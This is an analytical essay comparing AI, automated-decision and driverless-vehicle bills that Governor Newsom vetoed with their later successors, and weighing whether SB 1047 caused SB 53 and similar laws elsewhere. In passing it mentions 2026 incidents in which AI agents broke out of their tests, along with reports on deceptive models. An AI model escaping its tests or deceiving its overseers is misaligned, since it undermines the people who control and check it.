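The comparison covers bills Newsom vetoed from 2023 through 2025 that mainly concerned how people build, buy or use AI, automated decision systems or driverless vehicles. An automated decision system is software that produces a score, ranking or recommendation to help or replace a human decision-maker. A near-identical repeat of a vetoed bill counts as the same proposal. A proposal "led to law" if a later bill with the same purpose became law by 1 December 2026, whoever wrote it.

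This rule excludes general bills on privacy and social media. SB 274, for example, would have limited how long public agencies could keep data from automated number-plate readers, and SB 771 dealt with the liability of social media platforms. The table includes two bills from outside the rule for comparison: AB 3048, a California privacy bill about web browsers, and HB 2094, a Virginia bill on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending.

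The official records for this comparison are the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), its 2025 edition, and the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 10.13.25* (2025). None sorts bills by subject, so the comparison may miss a bill whose title doesn't show that it concerns AI.

| Vetoed bill | Governor's main objection | What followed | What the successor cut | Months from veto to law |
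|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (September 2023) and AB 2286 (September 2024): human operators in driverless trucks | A state department could already regulate them | AB 33 passed the Assembly in 2025 and stalled in the Senate | Everything except commercial deliveries | No law |
| AB 3061 (September 2024): reports from driverless-vehicle companies | Not confirmed | SB 1246 passed the Senate in 2026; final outcome not confirmed | Not comparable | Not confirmed |
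| SB 892 (September 2024): state purchases of automated decision systems | Cost, and disruption of existing work | No successor identified | – | No law |
| SB 1047 (September 2024): frontier models | Selected models by cost and size, not actual risk | SB 53 became law | Audits, full shutdown, release ban, duty of care | 12 |
| SB 7 (October 2025): automated decisions about workers | Notices and restrictions too broad | SB 947 became law | Hiring and promotion, contractors, most advance notices | Almost 12 |
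| SB 11 (October 2025): AI copies of real people | Compulsory warnings might not deter misuse | No successor identified | – | No law |
| AB 1064 (October 2025): children's chatbots | Might have shut minors out of chatbots altogether | SB 1119, on the same subject, became law | Not established | 11 |
| *Not in the main count:* AB 3048 (September 2024): privacy settings in browsers and phones | Rule for phone operating systems | AB 566 became law | Phone operating systems | Just over 12 |
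| *Not in the main count:* HB 2094 (Virginia, March 2025): AI in important decisions | Burden on business and jobs | No comparable law identified | – | No law |

### Three proposals out of seven

Three of the seven vetoed California proposals (43%) led to laws. Without SB 1047, the figure is two of six (33%). Both rates are far higher than the success rate of ordinary bills in Congress, but the California bills had already passed both houses of the state legislature once.

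The rate depends on a few uncertain cases. SB 1119 deals with the same subject as AB 1064 but may not have grown out of it. If SB 1119 doesn't count as a successor, the rate falls to two in seven (29%). If SB 1246 became law and counts as AB 3061's successor, the rate rises to four in seven (57%). Adding the browser bill and the Virginia bill to the original count gives four in nine (44%).

With only seven proposals, changing one outcome would move the rate by 14 percentage points. The seven are also not a random sample of vetoed AI bills, because one governor vetoed them all. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 10% to 82%.

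Some of the proposals may still return. Legislators have had only one session year to revive the bills that Newsom vetoed in October 2025, and the 2026 vetoes are too recent to assess. Mondaq describes three AI and privacy bills vetoed in September 2026, including one on AI in psychotherapy that Newsom rejected partly for its imprecise definitions. In November, Governor Hochul vetoed a New York bill that would have required AI services to warn users that answers may be inaccurate. One of its sponsors, Clyde Vanel, hopes to reach a compromise with her next year, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*.

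All the successors that became law did so about a year after the veto, but this is little evidence of how much momentum they had. Newsom signs or vetoes most major bills in September and October, so a successor that passes at the first opportunity will usually become law about 12 months after the veto.

### Successors that answered the veto message

AB 3048, the browser bill, is the clearest example of a legislator following a governor's instructions. It would have required browsers and mobile operating systems to offer a setting that tells every website not to sell or share the user's personal data. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 3048 (Lowenthal) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024) asked for a veto. Newsom (2024), in *AB 3048 Veto Message*, objected only that developers, not regulators, should first settle the design questions for operating systems.

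Assembly member Josh Lowenthal tried again with AB 566, which the California State Assembly called "virtually identical" to the vetoed bill. It still covered mobile operating systems at first, but he had removed them by June 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 566 (Lowenthal)* (2025) says he did so in response to the veto message. The committee knew of no opposition by then. The Assembly approved the final text 57 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA AB566*, and it became law in October.

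The cut removed the mobile requirement, which consumers arguably needed most. Newsom had noted that no major mobile operating system offered such a setting, whereas users of the main browsers could install a plug-in. AB 566 makes the browser setting easier to find, but it does not address data collected by other apps on a phone.

Newsom had more objections to SB 7, Senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses" bill. He criticised its "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", defended employers' use of customer ratings, and wanted to see how upcoming privacy regulations worked before adding a law.

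McNerney introduced SB 947, a narrower version of SB 7, on 2 February 2026. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* describes it as an answer to the veto letter. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists the veto of SB 7 as sustained on 2 March, so McNerney didn't wait for the Legislature to consider an override. Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September. That left little time to evaluate any new regulations, so his wish to wait for them was probably the objection he held least firmly.

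From July 2027, a California employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies on one "primarily", a term the law doesn't define, must have a person check the decision, using either the data behind the system's output or other supporting information, and must notify the employee when announcing the decision. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, the supporting information can include relevant customer reviews, so the law partly meets Newsom's objection about ratings.

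Suppose a delivery company's software recommends dismissing a driver for low productivity. SB 7 would generally have required the company to tell its drivers about the software before using it. SB 947 lets the company wait until it dismisses the driver to disclose the software, but requires a person to confirm the software's finding before the dismissal. SB 947 doesn't cover independent contractors, although SB 7 would have. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* points out that the new law also doesn't cover job applicants rejected by similar software.

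The veto of AB 1064, the children's chatbot bill, is harder to interpret. Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill's restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally stop minors from using chatbots at all. But he had just signed a milder law, SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial. SB 1119, which he signed on 10 September 2026, goes further by requiring independent child-safety audits and letting a child who suffers actual harm sue. Newsom was therefore willing to accept substantial duties on chatbot companies, even if SB 1119 took nothing from the vetoed text.

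### Three attempts to keep drivers in trucks

The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sponsored AB 316, the bill that failed most often. It would have required a human safety operator in every driverless vehicle weighing at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). It passed the Assembly 69 to 4 and the Senate 36 to 2, according to Transport Topics' *Newsom Vetoes Bill Requiring Human in Autonomous Trucks*. Newsom vetoed it in September 2023, calling it unnecessary because the Department of Motor Vehicles already had authority to write rules.

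Legislators sent Newsom nearly the same bill, AB 2286, a year later, after a 70–1 vote in the Assembly. In his *AB 2286 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) said the bill's backers had not accepted several rounds of amendments from his office. He preferred the department's draft rules, which would let companies move in stages from testing to trucks with nobody aboard.

The third attempt, AB 33, was much narrower. The California Air Resources Board's *Assembly Bill 33 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (2-Year)* (2025) describes it as a ban on delivering commercial goods to homes and businesses in vehicles without a human operator. LegiScan's *CA AB33* shows that the bill passed the Assembly in May 2025, but that a senator had it moved to the Senate's inactive file that September. It apparently stayed there until the session ended.

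In April 2026, the department adopted rules that lifted California's ban on heavy driverless vehicles. Companies must first test with a safety driver and complete 500,000 miles at each stage of certification. The change left the drivers' union with less protection than it had before its first bill, though the bills did not cause that loss. The Teamsters sued in August, arguing that the department had not properly studied the economic effects. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco said the department had spent more than a year on proposals, hearings and revisions (*California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

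A new governor may help the Teamsters more than a fourth bill under Newsom would have. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) reported that Xavier Becerra, now governor-elect, supported keeping human drivers.

### Why some proposals came back

A persistent author or sponsor seems to help but is not enough. Wiener, McNerney and Lowenthal each tried again and succeeded, but they also made concessions. The Teamsters tried just as hard but refused the governor's amendments the second time. Large majorities helped even less. The truck bill won 70 votes in the Assembly and SB 1047 only 48, but of the two, only SB 1047 led to a law.

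A specific veto message makes a successor easier to write. McNerney could shorten a list of duties, and Lowenthal could resolve most of the dispute by deleting two words. But a legislator still has to attempt a successor. When Newsom vetoed SB 11, he objected only to a compulsory warning link in tools that make realistic copies of people's voices or likenesses. An author could have removed that requirement and kept the rest, but no such bill is among the laws that followed.

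None of the successor bills needed opponents to change sides completely. The Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 947, but the bill still passed its final Senate vote 29 to 10, according to LegiScan's *CA SB947*. Opposition to the browser bill had largely died down once the operating-system rule was removed. SB 53 falls between these two cases, with far fewer opponents than SB 1047 but still some.

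No obvious crisis preceded the browser law or the workplace law, so a dramatic event wasn't necessary either. When driverless taxis stalled in the road during a San Francisco blackout in 2025, the Teamsters gained a vivid example of the danger they had warned about, but the department still lifted the truck ban a few months later. Public alarm is of limited use to a bill's supporters if the governor prefers a different remedy and already has the power to adopt it.

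Newsom's power to act through state agencies may best explain the pattern. After vetoing the truck bills, he could leave the matter to a department he controlled. He rejected SB 892 partly because state agencies were already working on safe AI purchasing under his 2023 executive order. In both cases, he could get much of what he wanted without another bill. In the bargaining model, a governor in that position has little reason to make concessions. No California agency had comparable authority over frontier models in 2024, so Newsom needed the Legislature if he wanted binding safety rules for their developers. SB 7 is a partial exception, because he signed its successor even though a state agency was already writing related regulations.

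Virginia's case is a reason not to rely too much on any of these explanations. Governor Glenn Youngkin, who vetoed HB 2094, left office in January 2026. His departure removed the most obvious obstacle, but Virginia did not quickly enact a comparable law under the new governor. SB 384, the study of independent verification, deals with a different question.

### Where SB 1047 is unusual

As with the workplace and browser bills, SB 1047's author returned at the next opportunity with a less demanding bill, and the governor who had vetoed the original signed it. But the successors to the other two bills, SB 947 and AB 566, kept the original main duty and applied it to fewer cases. SB 947 still requires employers to have a person check certain automated decisions, and AB 566 still requires browser companies to build the privacy setting. SB 53 replaced most of SB 1047's duties to prevent harm with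 duties to describe what a company does about it.

Wiener's cuts also matched the veto message less closely. Lowenthal removed exactly what Newsom had objected to, and McNerney removed most of it, but Wiener mainly gave up provisions that the message had not mentioned. Someone who had read only the veto messages could have predicted the main features of AB 566 and SB 947, but not those of SB 53.

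Newsom commissioned an expert report after vetoing SB 1047, but he left the truck rules to a department that was already drafting them. Of these proposals, only SB 1047 had a successor that Newsom later urged legislators to strengthen with powers from the vetoed bill.

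## Would the later laws have passed without SB 1047

SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all contain parts of SB 1047, but they might have passed without it. The bill's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if Wiener had never introduced it.

The answer depends on what would have taken SB 1047's place. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, Wiener said that people from AI companies and start-ups first raised the subject with him at dinners and salons. In 2023, about six months before SB 1047, he published an outline of a bill for comment and got very few responses. If he had stopped there, the same people could have gone to another legislator or tried again a year later. He could also have introduced a smaller bill in 2024. Much of the disagreement over SB 1047 arises because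 supporters tend to compare it with no bill, while critics compare it with the smaller one.

### What each law would have lacked

Without SB 1047 and its veto, Newsom probably would not have appointed the expert group whose report shaped SB 53, and Wiener would have had no earlier text to cut down. California would therefore have been very unlikely to pass anything close to SB 53 in September 2025. It might still have passed some other disclosure law by the end of 2026, because the large companies already had safety policies that legislators could make compulsory.

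New York's law depended on SB 1047 in two ways: Bores modelled his first draft on it, and Hochul later replaced his text with that of SB 1047's successor. Without SB 1047, Bores might still have written a bill to hold companies to their promises. But Hochul would have had no California law to copy, leaving her to sign, veto or renegotiate Bores's own text. New York could have ended up with a stricter law or with none.

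Illinois legislators could hardly have passed SB 315 in 18 days without two other states' AI safety laws to copy. Most of its text came directly from those two laws, but of the three, SB 315 is the least likely to have passed in 2026 without SB 1047.

Newsom's November 2026 plan is the easiest to imagine without SB 1047. AI agents would presumably have broken out of their tests anyway, and a governor facing public alarm might well have asked for the power to shut down models. But he would have had less existing law to build on, since much of his plan adds outside checks and minimum standards to the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires.

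### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Statistics can't separate SB 1047's effect from everything else, because there are so few laws and the drafters of each one copied from the last. In such cases, political scientists use process tracing, which means looking within a single case for evidence of how a cause produced its result. In one standard test, called a hoop test, researchers look for evidence that must exist if the explanation is right. If it's missing, the explanation is nearly ruled out, but finding it proves little. In another, called a smoking-gun test, they look for evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were wrong. Finding it strongly confirms the explanation, while not finding it weakens the explanation only a little.

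Suppose someone initially puts the chance that SB 1047 caused a later law at 50%. For the hoop test, suppose the evidence would turn up 95% of the time if SB 1047 caused the law and 50% of the time if it didn't. Finding the evidence raises the probability to about 66%, while failing to find it lowers the probability to 9%. For the smoking gun test, suppose the evidence would turn up 30% of the time if SB 1047 caused the law and 2% of the time if it didn't. Finding the evidence then raises the probability from 50% to 94%, while failing to find it lowers the probability only to 42%.

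If the veto led to the later laws, work on them should have started after it. SB 53 easily meets this condition, since Wiener introduced it at the first opportunity, but that version was limited. The stricter duties were added on 8 July 2025, three weeks after the expert report. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) puts the US Senate's removal of a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a spending bill one week before that date. Either event explains the timing of the stricter duties better than the veto does. In Illinois, Edly-Allen introduced her first version in February 2026, more than 16 months after the veto but only two months after Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, so New York's law looks like the more immediate trigger.

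**People.** SB 53 also passes this hoop test, since it had the same author as SB 1047 and two of the same sponsors. The other states had new lead legislators, though Wiener said that he and his colleagues worked with members in New York and elsewhere. But this evidence equally supports a rival explanation, that people determined enough to try again after a veto might have got a law passed without SB 1047, perhaps by starting with something smaller.

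Later bills clearly borrowed text from SB 1047. Wiener said he built the first version of SB 53 from the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. The first draft of the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit clause repeat wording from SB 1047 that is too distinctive to be a coincidence. But this copying doesn't show that the later laws would have failed without SB 1047.

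A participant's praise for SB 1047 is stronger evidence if it goes against the speaker's interest. On the day of the veto, Nathan Calvin, whose organisation sponsored the bill, said in a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office that it had "inspired a national movement", but a sponsor could be expected to say that. Wiener's remark that SB 1047's liability approach "didn't fly" is better evidence, because he was admitting that the defeat had made him change course.

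Bores also had some reason to keep his distance from a bill that had provoked a national fight, yet he said in early 2025 that he had drawn on criticism of it. In *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he chose his $100 million threshold partly because of objections that "previous regulation" would catch start-ups. SB 1047 already had a $100 million threshold by then, so he was keeping a provision that addressed that objection.

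Opponents also gave SB 1047 some credit. *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047* (Bailey, 2024) argued that the veto could lead to more pragmatic policy, but called the debate over the bill an encouraging sign that policymakers were beginning to pay attention to AI. None of these people said that a later law would have failed without SB 1047, which would have been direct evidence of the bill's counterfactual impact.

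### Other causes that could have produced the same laws

Six other developments could have led states to regulate frontier models. Each accounts for some provisions better than SB 1047 does.

| Rival cause | What it explains better than SB 1047 | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' voluntary safety policies | The duty to publish and follow a framework that the company writes itself | Fines, whistleblower protection, CalCompute |
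| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Perhaps why large companies resisted disclosure less | Public rather than private disclosure; the compute threshold |
| Faster AI progress | Reports on deceptive models and on risks from internal use | Why the laws began in California |
| Federal inaction | Why states acted at all | Why they acted in 2025, and with these provisions |
| Governors' ambitions | Newsom's promotion of SB 53 and his 2026 plan as national models | The details of the duties |
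| The 2026 incidents | Reporting of loss of control, state shutdown orders, checks during training | All three enacted laws |

Companies' voluntary policies are the strongest rival explanation for the later laws. Bores said that the safety protocols in his bill were largely "in line with commitments" that companies had made to the Biden administration, and Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 would turn such commitments into law. SB 53 also resembles those commitments more than it resembles SB 1047, because it lets each company set its own safety standard. But the companies made the commitments in 2023, and for two years no state required companies to keep them. Making them law still required someone to write a bill and find the votes.

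The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, could also have influenced SB 53. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025, two days after Wiener expanded SB 53, but he could have seen earlier drafts. However, the EU Act has companies give their safety plans privately to a government agency, while SB 53 requires public disclosure, a difference Wiener's office presented as deliberate. The EU also presumes that models above 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk, while the American threshold is 10^26. The American threshold is not good evidence of SB 1047's influence either, since President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already used it.

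Progress in AI gave the experts better evidence to cite. Their June 2025 report said the evidence of weapons risks had grown even since their March draft. The stronger evidence could explain why Newsom was more willing to sign a bill in 2025, but it can't have prompted the RAISE Act. In January 2025, Bores told MIT Technology Review, "We're not talking about any model that exists right now."

Federal inaction can't explain why SB 53 passed in 2025 in particular, because it had already lasted for decades. Newsom defended the law partly by citing "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", in a signing statement quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, but Wiener complained that Congress had passed no significant technology regulation since the 1990s. The new development in 2025 was that Congress nearly banned state AI laws. If the ban had passed in July, expanding SB 53 might have been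 pointless.

Ambition is a weak explanation for Newsom's decisions because it fits both his veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53. After the veto, thezvi suggested that Newsom was protecting his chances of becoming president, and someone could now say the same about the signing. Anyone who explains the decisions by ambition has to show that the politics changed between them.

thezvi also listed things that might bring Newsom round, including AI incidents, a much more capable model and a change in his political incentives. He made the list in 2024, so nobody can say he fitted it to later events. The incidents of 2026 and Newsom's response match it well. They can't explain the earlier laws. Even Governor Pritzker's signature on SB 315 came on 6 July 2026, a few days before the attack on Hugging Face.

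### The case that SB 1047 backfired

Critics of SB 1047 claim that it hardened the opposition, encouraged attempts to override state laws, and delayed a modest law by a year.

Anton Leicht, who is sympathetic to AI safety, made the first claim. He argued that before SB 1047, advocates could present safety rules as common sense that nobody had much reason to fight. The bill, he said, drew industry, open-source developers and sceptical academics into an alliance that would be ready for the next one. In *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, he wrote that the veto left supporters with "all the harms of a polarised debate and still no law". Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* gave a similar history from the opposite side, claiming that the safety movement had prospered in a "political vacuum" until SB 1047 gave academics and industry a reason to lobby.

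Some of this came true. Organised opponents were ready for the RAISE Act, and they later spent heavily on elections. Leicht also feared that the veto had turned compute thresholds into "politically damaged goods", but every later law includes one. Polarisation did not stop the Illinois House from passing SB 315 unanimously. Leicht said that his criticisms did not show the strategy had been mistaken from the start.

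From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal* is direct evidence for the second claim. It presented a draft federal bill, written with the policy analyst Dean Ball, that would stop states from passing laws like SB 1047. The bill would presume that a person who misuses a model is responsible for the harm, unless that person could show that the model had failed. States could still regulate particular uses, such as deepfakes or AI in medicine.

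But SB 1047 was only one of several reasons for wanting to override state laws. *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) cited it alongside the thousand AI bills that legislators had introduced in the first months of 2025, most of them in the states. It also cited Colorado's law on AI discrimination; the state's governor had asked Congress for a national rule. The paper traced the idea of a moratorium to a May 2024 report from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. That same month, SB 1047 passed the California Senate and Colorado's governor signed the discrimination law.

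According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), the moratorium would have blocked both SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. LawAI expected that any later attempt would need some substantive federal AI policy to have a realistic chance. If so, some of what critics count as damage may be a benefit. The Carnegie Endowment found that Congress usually regulates when industry fears a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one, and strict state bills add to that fear.

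By December 2026, the proposals in Congress were becoming more favourable to the states. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats had won both houses and that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules.

### Whether a smaller bill could have passed in 2024

Ball also gave the most useful version of the third claim. *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in Hyperdimensional the day after the veto, argued that the bill was so sweeping that people seriously debated only its liability rules, while the duty of cloud operators to identify customers "barely warranted discussion". Ball proposed splitting the bill up and guessed that honest work on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency would produce something sensible. If Wiener had begun that way, a modest law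 could have taken effect in January 2025, a year before SB 53 did. What California lost in that year would have been mainly whistleblower protection and enforcement, since several large companies were publishing safety policies anyway.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* that Wiener had already weakened the bill a lot and that the companies had ignored his concessions. Alexander thought it was up to Ball to show that any opponents would have accepted a slightly weaker version. He also listed gains that didn't depend on a law, such as new allies on the left and proof of public support, and predicted, "Next year we'll get the actual policy victory."

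Alexander argued that the bill couldn't have been as damaging as opponents claimed, because AI stocks hardly reacted to the veto. They rose about 0.5% on average on the next trading day, the same as the Nasdaq index. A prediction market had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, so if it would have cut a company's value by 3%, the veto should have raised the share price by about 1%. A change that small is hard to tell from ordinary daily movement, so the evidence counts against a very large cost but not a moderate one. Still, if the opposition was out of proportion to the cost, a smaller bill might have provoked much of the same opposition. Kate Brennan of the research group AI Now Institute told MIT Technology Review that SB 1047 had become "a referendum on whether AI should be regulated at all".

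Later events support each of them in part. The Senate passed the first version of SB 53 with no votes against, as Ball would have expected, and California did adopt transparency rules and some whistleblower protection. But audits proved much harder than he had hoped, and the main trade associations still didn't fully accept SB 53 after Wiener dropped liability. The unanimous vote also came after the fight over SB 1047, when a bill with only SB 1047's two mildest parts may have been a relief.

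Some supporters were also wrong about the alternatives. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* called SB 1047 "the only viable path to AI regulation in the near term", but California enacted a frontier AI law a year later.

### Putting numbers on the disagreement

A simple estimate shows where a sceptic and a believer part ways:

Value of SB 1047 = (chance of a law with SB 1047 − chance without it) × value of the law + value of months gained − cost of added opposition

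The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose that a state law comparable to SB 53, passed by the end of 2026, is worth 100 points if it stays in force for five years, or about 1.7 points a month.

| | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a law with SB 1047 | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a law without it | 70% | 30% |
| Value of the difference | +10 | +50 |
| Months gained or lost | 12 lost: −20 | 6 gained: +10 |
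| Cost of added opposition | −15 | −5 |
| Total | −25 | +55 |

The sceptic's and believer's totals differ by 80 points, of which 40 come from the chance of a law without SB 1047, 30 from timing and 10 from opposition. If the sceptic accepted the believer's 30% for the chance of a law without SB 1047 and changed nothing else, the sceptic's total would rise from −25 to +15. Accepting only the believer's figure for opposition would raise it to −15.

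This version slightly overstates timing, because a gain or loss of months matters only if a law would have passed either way. Correcting for that reduces the gap to 67 points, and the chances still account for 40 of them. The estimate also assumes that the law does good, and the signs reverse if SB 53 is harmful.

The sceptic's 15-point deduction for opposition is probably too high. Suppose the worst result of that opposition is that Congress overrides state laws at the start of 2028 and puts nothing in their place. A law that took effect in January 2026 would lose three of its five years, or 60 points. For the expected loss to reach 15 points, SB 1047 must have raised the chance of an override by 25 percentage points. That is hard to believe, because many other bills added to the pressure on Congress to override state laws, and the Senate had rejected the idea almost unanimously.

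There is little evidence for estimating the most important number, the chance that a law would have passed without SB 1047. All three states with comparable laws by July 2026 had copied text that traced back to SB 1047, directly or through another state. This is weak evidence that the chance was low, because once California had a law, other states had little reason to write their own from scratch, even if their legislators had been ready to pass one. Colorado and the EU both adopted AI laws in 2024 independently of SB 1047, though Colorado's dealt with a different problem. A chance of about 50% seems reasonable. With no months gained or lost and 10 points subtracted for opposition, SB 1047 would then be worth 20 points, or about a fifth of a law.
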